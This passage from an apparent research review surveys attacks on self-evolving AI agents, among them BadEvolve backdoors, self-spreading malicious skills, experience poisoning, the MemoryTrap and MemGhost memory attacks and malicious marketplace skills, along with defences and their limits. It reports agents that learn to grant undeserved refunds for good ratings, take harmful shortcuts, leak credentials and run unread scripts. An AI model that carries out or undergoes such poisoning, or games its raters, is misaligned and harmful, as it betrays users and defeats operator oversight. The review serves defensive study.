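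### An attacker who can only submit tasks

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who submits tasks and the reference answers for grading them. The agent, rather than the attacker, produces the trajectories by doing the tasks. The attacker aims to create a backdoor, a harmful rule that takes effect only when a later task contains a certain marker, called a trigger.

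The researchers call their method, BadEvolve, failure-aware because the attacker learns from its own unsuccessful attempts, not from tasks the victim failed. The attacker practises on a similar agent and checks where each attempt broke down. The evolver may have left the rule out of the skill, or the agent may not have loaded the skill, may have ignored the rule, or may have followed it without the intended effect. The attacker then revises the tasks to fix the step that failed. It discards revisions that make the attack worse and keeps a record of them to avoid repeating mistakes.

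In the main tests, the victim agent received 20 poisoned tasks along with 40 or 50 clean ones, a much larger poisoned share than in the SkillClaw experiments. The agent used Kimi-K2.5 with four skill-learning systems and three sets of tasks. The planted behaviour was only to copy a code from the task into the output. The agent did this in an average of 79.6% of later tasks that contained the trigger, with a range of 59.3% to 100%. TBA, an attack that builds its tasks from a fixed recipe, had an average success rate of 37.6%. The agent's accuracy on clean tasks fell by an average of 1.1 points.

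Making the agent give wrong answers was harder. One planted rule was to add one to a correct numerical answer whenever the trigger appeared. With a system called A-Evolve, such rules spoiled 80.0% of the answers that would otherwise have been right for Kimi-K2.5 and 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Trace2Skill, they spoiled 34.0% for Kimi-K2.5. The attacker's reference answers listed the wrong results as correct, so this attack resembles reward poisoning in reinforcement learning.

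The attacker needs to know how the victim's learning system works and have its clean training tasks, but doesn't need to know which language model the victim uses. In tests with two of the systems, BadEvolve still averaged 84.6% when the attacker practised on a different model from the victim's.

Lin, Wu and colleagues did not test a dedicated defence. However, SkillOpt, one of the four systems, rejects any change that lowers the agent's score on a separate set of tasks. The code-copying attack still succeeded in 66.7% to 100% of triggered tasks on SkillOpt, because the separate tasks did not contain the trigger and so did not activate the backdoor. Having a trusted person write the reference answers might prevent the agent from learning to give wrong answers, but it would not prevent the code-copying attack, which used correct reference answers.

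### Copying a malicious example

An agent can also acquire a harmful skill by reading someone else's. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write new tools using skills from a shared library as examples. The attacker publishes a malicious skill in the library, as people have already done on public marketplaces. The agent copies the harmful code into a tool of its own, runs that tool and saves it as a new skill, without ever having to run the attacker's original.

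The researchers placed eight malicious skills in a library with 232 ordinary ones. Six models then worked on 153 real software problems from a test called SWE-bench Verified, and for each problem the agent saw the five skills that matched it most closely. The harmful code tried to steal passwords and keys, but the researchers supplied fake ones and kept the experiment isolated from the internet. They measured how often an agent saved a new malicious skill, which depends on two steps:

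$$\text{self-poisoning rate} = P(\text{malicious skill retrieved}) \times P(\text{copied} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Every model retrieved a malicious skill for 78.4% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied it in 53.3% of those cases, giving the highest self-poisoning rate, 41.8%. GPT-OSS-120B copied it in 25.9% of them, for a rate of 20.3%. The other models were Devstral-Small-2, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.7. Unlike the SkillJack and SkillClaw studies, this one checked whether the harmful code ran. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the code contacted the attacker's simulated server in 62 of the 153 tasks.

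Much of the attack's success came from wrapping the harmful code in program structure that models tend to copy. Without the wrapping, the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 11.1%, which is still high for an attack that relies only on the agent imitating examples.

Attackers could do better by describing their skills as suitable for one kind of task. Across the three groups of tasks targeted, these descriptions raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's copying rate from 36.6% to 63.5%. The highest rate, 86.7%, came from the same model on a group of just 15 problems. The model still scored 46.7% in a control experiment without the harmful code or its wrapping, so the attack accounts for only part of the 86.7%.

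Agents had many chances to copy because the researchers asked them to write a reusable tool for every problem and used problems that suited the planted skills. On all 500 problems in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. The researchers found rates similar to their main results in two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

### When the copies spread

Each new malicious skill can serve as an example for the next. Wu and colleagues tested whether this could continue without the attacker. They removed the planted skills after the first round, then repeatedly replaced half of the remaining library with skills the agent had written, over five rounds. Qwen3-Coder-Next's self-poisoning rate rose to 68%. Gemma-4-31B's rose slightly to 29.4%, and Devstral-Small-2's held steady. The attack died out quickly with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, and declined slowly with GPT-OSS-120B.

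The researchers explain this with a formula like those for infectious diseases:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here q is the number of times per round that an agent retrieves a malicious skill, c is the chance that it copies the skill each time, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If an agent retrieves a malicious skill four times, copies it half the time and keeps half of the copies, ρ is 1, so each malicious skill produces one more on average. The copies can multiply if ρ is above 1, and they eventually die out if it is below 1.

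DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious skills more readily than Gemma-4-31B, but the skills it wrote were so specialised that it rarely retrieved them again. The formula still predicted that the attack would keep spreading. Wu and colleagues think it did so because it doesn't account for how similar copies compete for the same few retrieval slots.

### Checks before a skill is saved

Removing the attacker's original skill leaves the agent's copies in place, which have new names and come from a trusted author. A blocklist of the attacker's skill names caught none of them. A standard code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after the researchers changed how the harmful code sent its data.

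The table compares several defences, all tested with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same 153 tasks. The text filter checks a new skill just before the agent saves it.

| Defence | Tasks that added a malicious skill | Tasks in which harmful code ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 62 |
| Excluding skills that match the task too closely | 32.0% | 48 |
| Text filter before saving | 0% | 49 |
| Same filter, slightly altered attack | 38.6% | 57 |
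| Warning in the agent's instructions | 0.7% | 0 |

The text filter stopped the original attack from spreading, but it acted too late to prevent theft, because the agent runs a new tool before saving it. A check before saving therefore needs to be combined with a restricted environment for running new code, with no real passwords or open internet connection. The filter also rejected 17% of harmless tools that resembled the malicious ones.

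The warning worked much better because it applied while the agent was writing. It told the agent to treat the kind of structure the attack used as suspicious and not to copy it unless the task required it. Across the six models and the main variations of the attack, the self-poisoning rate was at most 6.7%, or one case in a group of 15 tasks. The researchers found no significant loss in completed tasks. The warning also worked when they disguised the attack in several other ways, but they did not test attacks designed around its exact wording. General advice to be careful barely helped, leaving the rate at about 30%, so the warning may not work against attacks that look very different.

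*EvoSkill Injection* (2026) had less success with warnings in a different test. Its prompts told agents to check their skills or resolve conflicts between them when responding to a user. Harmful responses became less common, but agents refused more requests and still created and stored malicious skills. Wu and colleagues' warning applied earlier, when the agent was deciding what code to write.

For stronger protection, Wu and colleagues propose quarantining every new skill so that the agent cannot retrieve it. A curator must sign the skill before it can enter the main library. They prove that, whichever language model the agent uses, a quarantined skill has a negligible chance of spreading if nobody can forge the signature. Harmful code can still run once when the agent first writes the tool, and a curator could approve a malicious skill by mistake. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026)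 proposes a similar design with three levels of trust. New skills start at the lowest level, where they cannot influence the agent's decisions.

Quarantine also delays learning, because the agent cannot reuse a new skill until someone approves it. An agent that writes a tool for every task could produce more skills than a curator has time to review.

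## Harmful lessons from accurate or ordinary experience

Some harmful lessons contain no harmful code, false claims or suspicious instructions, which are what a curator will look for when reviewing new skills. An agent can draw a bad rule from correct but unusual cases. It can also become less safe by learning from ordinary work that nobody has tampered with.

### Unusual cases that teach a bad rule

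*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes Obsessive Experience Poisoning, an attack by an ordinary user. The attacker gives the agent unusual cases in which an uncommon method was right. In a step called reflection, the agent then writes a general rule from its recent cases. It later applies the rule to ordinary tasks, where the method is wrong or wasteful. The attacker cannot edit the agent's memory, but the attack, like MINJA, assumes that other users share that memory.

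In a harmless example from the paper, the agent books travel. In the attacker's records, the agent booked trips without checking the weather forecast, and a hurricane or blizzard then ruined them. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before every booking. Later, a user asks it to book a flight to Chicago for an indoor business meeting that they have to attend whatever the weather. The agent takes the extra step of checking the forecast anyway, and the user still gets the flight.

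One extra step matters little for a single booking, but the agent applies the rule to every booking. In tests of tool use, an agent using GPT-4o took an average of 1.18 steps per request after learning from honest experience and 2.87 after the attack. Over 1,000 requests, that adds 1,690 steps, each of which costs money.

In other subjects, the attack produced wrong answers. The researchers used 350 school mathematics questions, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required tools. They gave the agent ten of the attacker's cases, let it reflect, and measured how often it stored the harmful rule and how often the attack affected a later task. A tool-use task counted as affected if the agent took unnecessary steps.

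| GPT-4o | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the harmful rule | 77.4% | 68.3% | 85.1% |
| Later tasks affected | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |

The attack lowered the accuracy of an agent whose memory used LangChain, a common software library, from 92.9% to 38.6% in mathematics and from 85.7% to 44.9% in medicine. With no memory, the agent scored 90.6% and 83.7%, so without the attack, learning from experience added only about two points in each subject.

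Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow learned rules more closely. The evidence is mixed. The attack affected only about 30% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, far fewer than with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% in mathematics, but only from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. The GPT-5.4 agent also ran on different software, OpenClaw, so the model may not explain either result.

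### What a truth check misses

The attacker needs a method m that solves the unusual case but fails on most ordinary tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}[S(t, m)] < \epsilon$$

Here D is the range of ordinary tasks, S(t, m) is 1 if method m solves task t and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small number. The recorded case passes a truth check because the method works there, but the harm occurs in tasks that are not in the record. Checking the truth of the rule itself does not help either, because an instruction such as "Check the forecast before every booking" is neither true nor false.

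The agent makes a similar mistake during reflection, because it judges the method by the cases in front of it. If a share α of those cases are the attacker's, the method's apparent success rate is:

$$\hat J = \alpha\, \hat J_{\text{unusual}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat J_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose the method always works in the unusual cases and works in 5% of ordinary ones. If all ten recent cases come from the attacker, it seems to work every time. If only two do, it seems to work 24% of the time, and the agent has good reason to reject it. In the experiments, the attack likewise had little effect when the attacker supplied a small share of the cases and worked best when the attacker supplied all of them. On a busy shared agent, an attacker would struggle to reach that share unless the agent reflected on each user's cases separately.

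Wang and colleagues also tested a language model that audited users' messages and the agent's memory, though only in mathematics. It reduced the share of affected tasks from 59.1% to 40.3%, while a simpler filter for malicious prompts reduced it only to 58.6%. The auditor also reduced MINJA's success rate to 14.9% and MemoryGraft's to 5.4%. Its instructions told it to look for rules from special cases presented as general principles, as well as factual errors, but it still missed many of these rules.

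### The part played by invented disasters

Each of the attacker's cases includes a problem, a solution, and a description of the severe harm caused by the wrong choice. When the researchers removed the descriptions of harm, leaving correct but unusual cases, the attack affected only 14.6% of tasks in mathematics, 10.3% in medicine and 17.5% in tool use. Wang and colleagues think the descriptions work because models give great weight to avoiding severe harm.

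This weakens the claim that the attack uses only correct information. The hurricane that ruined a trip may never have happened, and the agent usually has no way to check. In one of the published medical cases, even the recorded solution is wrong, and the text about the consequences corrects it. A system that accepted outcome reports only from a trusted source, such as an airline's own records, might block much of this attack, but an attacker could still collect and use true stories of rare disasters.

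The agent's instructions probably helped the attacker too. The model had to analyse incident records as a safety analyst and state the most important principle for avoiding similar failures. A model that also had to say when a principle does not apply might write narrower rules.

In this attack, the harmful rule first appears in the summary, whereas summarising often removed the text planted in zombie agents. When Wang and colleagues showed the agent the cases themselves without asking for a rule, the attack affected fewer tasks: 47.1% in mathematics, 34.3% in medicine and 64.9% in tool use.

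In the tool-use test, the learned rule still affected 72% of tasks after 50 ordinary requests. A needless weather check never fails, so no later result contradicts the rule or would prompt GLOVE to re-test it.

The researchers tried two defences that check whether a lesson applies more widely before the agent saves it as a rule. In the first, the agent searched for a broader range of cases, which reduced the share of affected tasks to 37.4% in mathematics, 27.4% in medicine and 46.5% in tool use. In the second, several agents debated the rule, which reduced the shares to 28.9%, 21.4% and 30.7%. Debate prevented more than half of the attack's effect, but it requires several model calls for each lesson.

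### A goal that shifts little by little

An attacker can also spread their influence over many pages. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls one such attack objective drifting. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to choose cheaper products. The attacker adds text favouring something else, such as a particular brand, to product descriptions and search results. As the agent reads more of these pages, it may begin to choose by brand instead of price. The attacker watches what the agent does and adjusts the text, for up to 15 rounds.

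The success rate varied widely between models. It was 92.2% with Qwen-3, 79.2% with GPT-4o, 73.7% with GPT-5.1 and 67.4% with Llama-3.1, but only 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude was more vulnerable to the benchmark's separate memory-poisoning attack, which succeeded 38.8% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues say that each piece of added text looks harmless by itself, but their own defence tests cast some doubt on this. A small classifier that searched web pages and other tool results for malicious instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 73.7% to 7.8% with GPT-5.1, and from 79.2% to 13.3% with GPT-4o. Either much of the added text looked suspicious, or the classifier also flagged a lot of harmless text. Some of the attacker's strategies, such as claiming authority or overriding the user's stated preferences, are less harmless than praise for a brand.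 Repeating the user's request in every round helped less, leaving the success rate at 31.0% with GPT-5.1 and 51.7% with GPT-4o.

Objective drifting affects the task in progress, but the agent's update step might also save the result, for example as a note that the office prefers a certain brand. That note would be short and plausible and would contain none of the text that the classifier might have caught.

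### Agents that become less safe without an attacker

An agent can also learn something harmful even when nobody intends it to. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, a loss of safety caused by the agent's own adaptation. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

The researchers first tested models that train themselves. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model they tested became less safe after this training, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually over 200 steps of training. A separate agent that trained itself to use a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites.

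The second route is memory. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from past work, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent learned from 50 ordinary programming problems over three rounds, and was then given RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software. It refused 99.4% of these requests before learning and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

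An agent can also learn from its memory to please the person who rates it at someone else's expense. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 50. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had dropped sharply. According to the researchers, the agent began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings after that refund.

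The collapse shows how quickly a bad habit can form, but not how often this happens. The simulated customers' feedback may also have been far from ordinary. The scoring prompt printed with these experiments gives high marks only when a salesperson lies about a product, though it is unclear whether the refund test used the same prompt.

A larger test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote six past experiences in which a harmful shortcut had tended to succeed, then gave the agent a new request. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, while no model did so without the past experiences. However, the agent's instructions could also encourage the shortcut. In customer service,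 for example, they defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90.

The third route is the reuse of tools that the agent wrote for earlier tasks. In each of 25 tests, the first task led the agent to write a reusable tool, and the second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as unpacking a file that might have come from an attacker. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. That total includes 34.5% in which the tool itself was faulty and 31% in which the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These figures don't show how much reuse adds to the danger, since an agent that wrote new code for the second task might make the same mistakes.

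Shao and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack, in which they hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The agents were poor at spotting the code, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 poisoned projects.

The workflow result is the most surprising because the new workflow looked harmless. AFlow searched for the sequence of steps that worked best on ordinary coding problems with Qwen2.5-72B, and settled on writing three answers independently and then combining them or choosing the best. With this workflow, refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The researchers found that the selection step tended to choose more detailed answers, including detailed malicious code.

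If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refused only when all three were refusals, this preference would reduce the refusal rate to 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. But the three answers to one request are probably alike, so the selection step may explain only part of the fall. Still, a workflow can make an agent less safe without changing the model or giving it new information.

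### Whether harmless experience is enough

SE-Agent's memory gave the model more text to read as well as new strategies, and longer inputs alone can weaken a model's behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks on the web or in a simulated household, with the model's weights fixed. The agents then carried out harmful requests more often in every combination of seven models and three safety tests.

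In the comparison, agents received extra system instructions as long as the experience they replaced. The table shows the share of harmful requests that agents carried out in BrowserART, a safety test for web-browsing agents.

| Model | Before learning | With harmless experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
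| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more of this experience made GPT-4o less safe, even though each entry was harmless. They attribute this to the records of successful tasks, which show how to do things but almost never when to stop. For example, an agent that has learned to fill in forms will have many examples to follow when it is asked to fill one in for a fraud.

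Some of the increase came from improved competence. The researchers read through cases in which an agent had become unsafe after retrieving experience. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests, 38.9% of these cases occurred mainly because the memory had corrected an output formatting mistake that had previously kept the agent from completing the harmful task. A low rate of harm before learning therefore does not always reflect good judgement.

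When agents continued to learn during use, most of the decline in safety came early, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Letting agents remember refusals may help. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. If the agent remembered refusing those tasks, it later carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones. If it remembered only carrying them out, it became steadily less safe.

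In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that taking part may not make the agents less safe. In other tests, agents still took harmful shortcuts from memory and reused unsafe tools. Several of these researchers also worked on the original misevolution study, so these results don't independently confirm it. The report covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none as capable as the best models of late 2026.

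### Reminders and retraining

Most of the remedies that Shao and colleagues tried were short additions to the agent's instructions. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experiences as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to pay attention to safety.

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with the reminder |
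|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent: malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| 40 written cases: harmful shortcut taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow: malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each reminder recovered between about a quarter and a third of the lost safety. A reminder worked better for outside software. When the researchers told agents to assess a project's safety and refuse to use it if it seemed unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for poisoned projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. The researchers also tried additional safety training on the self-trained models, which raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself. Liu and colleagues were more critical of reminders, which they said offer only superficial protection.

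### Telling an attack from ordinary adaptation

The refund simulation suggests that an attacker might need to do very little. If one undeserved refund and one high rating can change an agent's habits, a dishonest customer could supply both. But the studies of misevolution do not measure how often this would work. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without anyone trying to lower it. An attacker who chose the agent's experiences carefully might cause a larger fall, while one who had to compete with many honest users might cause hardly any. The 40 written cases do not show how often an attack would work either, because the researchers put the experiences into memory by hand.

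Misevolution also makes the effect of an attack harder to measure. Harmless experience alone raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out from 37% to 51%. Comparing a poisoned agent only with one that had never learned anything would count those 14 points as an effect of the attack. Wang and colleagues made the right comparison, with an agent that had learned from unpoisoned experience.

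An operator who examines a single agent has a harder problem. Suppose the printer-paper agent's last three orders arrived late, and it has learned to pay for express delivery every time. Snow may have closed the roads, or the seller may have held back the parcels to earn the express fee. Either way, the agent records three late deliveries, then an on-time one after it paid more. Because the records are identical, no test of them can tell the two causes apart. A detector that flagged 90% of the delays caused by sellers would also flag 90% of those caused by snow.

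Even when the records differ, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one lesson in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest lessons. It would flag about 51 of the 1,000 lessons, and at most one would be the attack.

Evidence from outside the agent's record can help. The operator could check whether other customers' parcels were late that week, or whether one account supplied most of the cases behind a new rule. The second check would often detect Obsessive Experience Poisoning, which works best when the attacker supplies nearly all the cases, but it would miss a customer who teaches the agent a bad habit with a single refund.

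The operator can remove a harmful rule without knowing what caused it. Paying for express delivery every time is wasteful whether the agent learned to do it because of a snowstorm or a seller. But if the seller was responsible, the agent will probably learn the rule again from the next few orders, so the operator also has to stop it from learning from that seller's deliveries.

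## Memory and skill attacks on deployed products

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it within a day after it posted racist and abusive messages. Many of its worst posts involved no learning, because users had found that it would repeat whatever they told it to. It also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Writers often cite Tay as an early case of strangers teaching a deployed system to misbehave, but outsiders can't tell how much of its behaviour it learned from conversations, because Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe.

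A researcher who makes a current product misbehave shows that an attack is possible, and a developer who then changes the product confirms that the flaw was worth fixing. But neither the demonstration nor the fix shows that anyone has used the attack against a real victim.

### MemoryTrap: a package that rewrote Claude Code's memory

Cisco's researchers found a way for an outsider to write to the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called the attack MemoryTrap. Claude Code uses these files to keep notes about a user's preferences and projects. The version Cisco examined copied the first 200 lines of the files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's behavior. The model therefore treated the notes as rules from its user.

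The attack begins when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a software project that the attacker has prepared. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs. Once the developer approves, the package manager npm runs the packages' set-up scripts, as it normally does. The attacker's script overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer. It also changes Claude Code's global settings so that the attacker's text reaches the model before every prompt, and edits the command line's start-up file to turn the memory feature back on if the developer has switched it off. These changes survive a restart and affect unrelated projects.

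The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude obeyed it each time. They then planted false rules about security. When they asked where to store the secret key for an outside service, Claude recommended putting it directly in the project's source code, advised against safer methods, and gave no warning.

As with MemoryGraft, an attacker who can run code can steal files without using the agent's memory. Planting notes there also lets the attacker influence the developer's later work. If the agent puts a key into shared source code, everyone with access to the code can read it, and colleagues may copy the practice.

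In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler argues that a single poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. Cisco demonstrated that the attack persists across sessions and projects on one computer. The altered files belong to one person's account, so the attack would need shared memory or shared code to reach anyone else. Habler gives no measurements of this wider spread.

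Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by taking users' memories out of the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the danger, because the memories no longer have the same authority over the model. As Cisco describes it, however, the change does not stop a set-up script from editing the memory files or the settings. Anthropic treats scripts running under a user's account as the user, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. Other software makers take the same position, but it is harder to defend when the agent proposes the installation and the developer merely agrees.

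### OpenClaw with live accounts

Cisco showed what a poisoned agent might do, but not how often such an attack would succeed. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with full access. The researchers connected one installation to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a folder of files. The agent sent real emails, but only to addresses the researchers controlled, and Stripe ran in test mode, so no money moved.

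They divide what the agent keeps between sessions into capability, identity and knowledge. Capability means its skills, including any programs they contain. Identity covers the files that describe the agent's character, its rules and its owner. Knowledge is its memory of facts and habits.

The division is useful because each kind of poisoning works differently. A false memory that the owner regularly issues refunds makes a large batch of refunds look routine to the agent. If the owner's profile lists an attacker's address as a backup location, the agent may upload passwords there because it believes the owner has approved the destination. A poisoned skill can do harm without changing what the agent believes. One test skill correctly looked up an internet address while a hidden script deleted the agent's workspace.

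The researchers tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as leaking medical records, cancelling subscriptions and deleting emails. In most tests, they poisoned the agent in one session and made a related request in another, but about half of the knowledge tests used a single conversation. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs.

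| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model overall. It rejected a quarter of the attempts to plant a lasting false memory, while the other three models accepted at least 98% of them. Its capability result combines a 3.3% success rate for harmful instructions in a skill's written description with a 100% success rate for harmful code in a skill's scripts. The model usually refused harmful text that it read, but it ran scripts without reading them. GPT-5.4 sometimes inspected a script and refused to run it, which lowered the success rate of harmful code to 77.1%. Better judgement won't stop this attack unless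 something makes the model look at the code.

The researchers measured these rates for a well-placed attacker. They sent their messages through Telegram, one of the channels an owner uses to talk to OpenClaw, and the malicious skills were already installed. Someone who controls only a web page would have to get the agent to accept the same text from a less trusted source. The attacks also needed a later request, such as one for "the usual refund pass", that fit what the attacker had planted.

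Wang and colleagues then tested defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. The best defence was GuardianClaw, a security skill that gives the agent a checklist to complete before it acts.

| Defence | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts added to memory | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules added to identity files | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
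| GuardianClaw checklist | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist did little against poisoned skills because their scripts run without the agent checking it. It also had to be loaded at the start of each session, since the agent rarely used it otherwise. The scoring counts any request for confirmation as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score but be very tiresome to use.

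In another test, the researchers told the agent to be cautious about changing its identity and knowledge files and to wait for the owner's approval. Across the four models, this cut the success rate of malicious changes from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut that of legitimate updates from 100% to about 6%. Sonnet 4.5 accepted slightly more of the malicious changes (16.8%) than of the legitimate ones (13.2%), so the instruction made it accept fewer changes without making it better at telling the two apart. An owner who answered the agent's requests could still approve the useful updates, but would have to spot the malicious ones.

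### Demonstrations that need less access

Other researchers have planted memories without using the owner's channel. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one email to an inbox the agent reads. The agent saves a false fact without telling the user and relies on it in a later session. This worked in 87.5% of test runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit and Sonnet 4.6. The agent was running in the background in these tests, so the user was unlikely to notice the attack. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they didn't measure how many such emails a spam filter would catch.

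An attack can succeed even when the model recognises it. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a security researcher got Claude to store false information about its user in 5 of 10 attempts. Every time, the model's reasoning either identified a possible attack or questioned whether it should store the information. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. Anthropic's instructions for the memory tool tell Claude never to store commands word for word, but that rule doesn't cover false facts.

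According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The problem therefore affects more than one developer's design.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

The best evidence of memory poisoning by people other than researchers comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) found businesses using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary of the page, the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

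Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links that appeared in email traffic. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one of them sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available, and their makers promote them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

For the printer-paper office, this could be as simple as an employee clicking a button on a paper seller's blog. The button puts a request in the box where the employee normally types. A defence that distrusts web pages but trusts the user may let it through, because the employee technically made the request, though without reading it. Months later, the employee asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and it favours that seller.

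Microsoft documents attempts to change assistants' memories but does not count how many succeeded. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. Its claim that the technique is already widespread is hard to judge, because we don't know how many links the researchers examined to find their 50 examples. Email traffic would not include buttons that people clicked directly on websites, so the real number could be much higher.

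When a remembered advertisement leads an assistant to trust a website, the assistant may also trust whatever visitors post there. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comment sections or forums.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Criminals have attacked agents through skills. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as tools for tracking cryptocurrency, summarising videos or updating software. Their instructions told the user to install another program first, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By mid-February 2026, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

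Two academic papers, *Do Not Mention This to the User* and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned much larger collections of skills and found far lower shares of malicious ones than Koi did.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, mid-February | more than 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
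| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |

The shares aren't directly comparable. Koi examined one marketplace during a large campaign. The 157 skills are those the researchers confirmed as malicious, and the 82 are only those that hid their purpose behind a legitimate-looking function. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 cases on ClawHub by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a doubtful estimate that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub, which doesn't fit Koi's count. All of these figures cover the skills attackers published and don't show how many people installed them.

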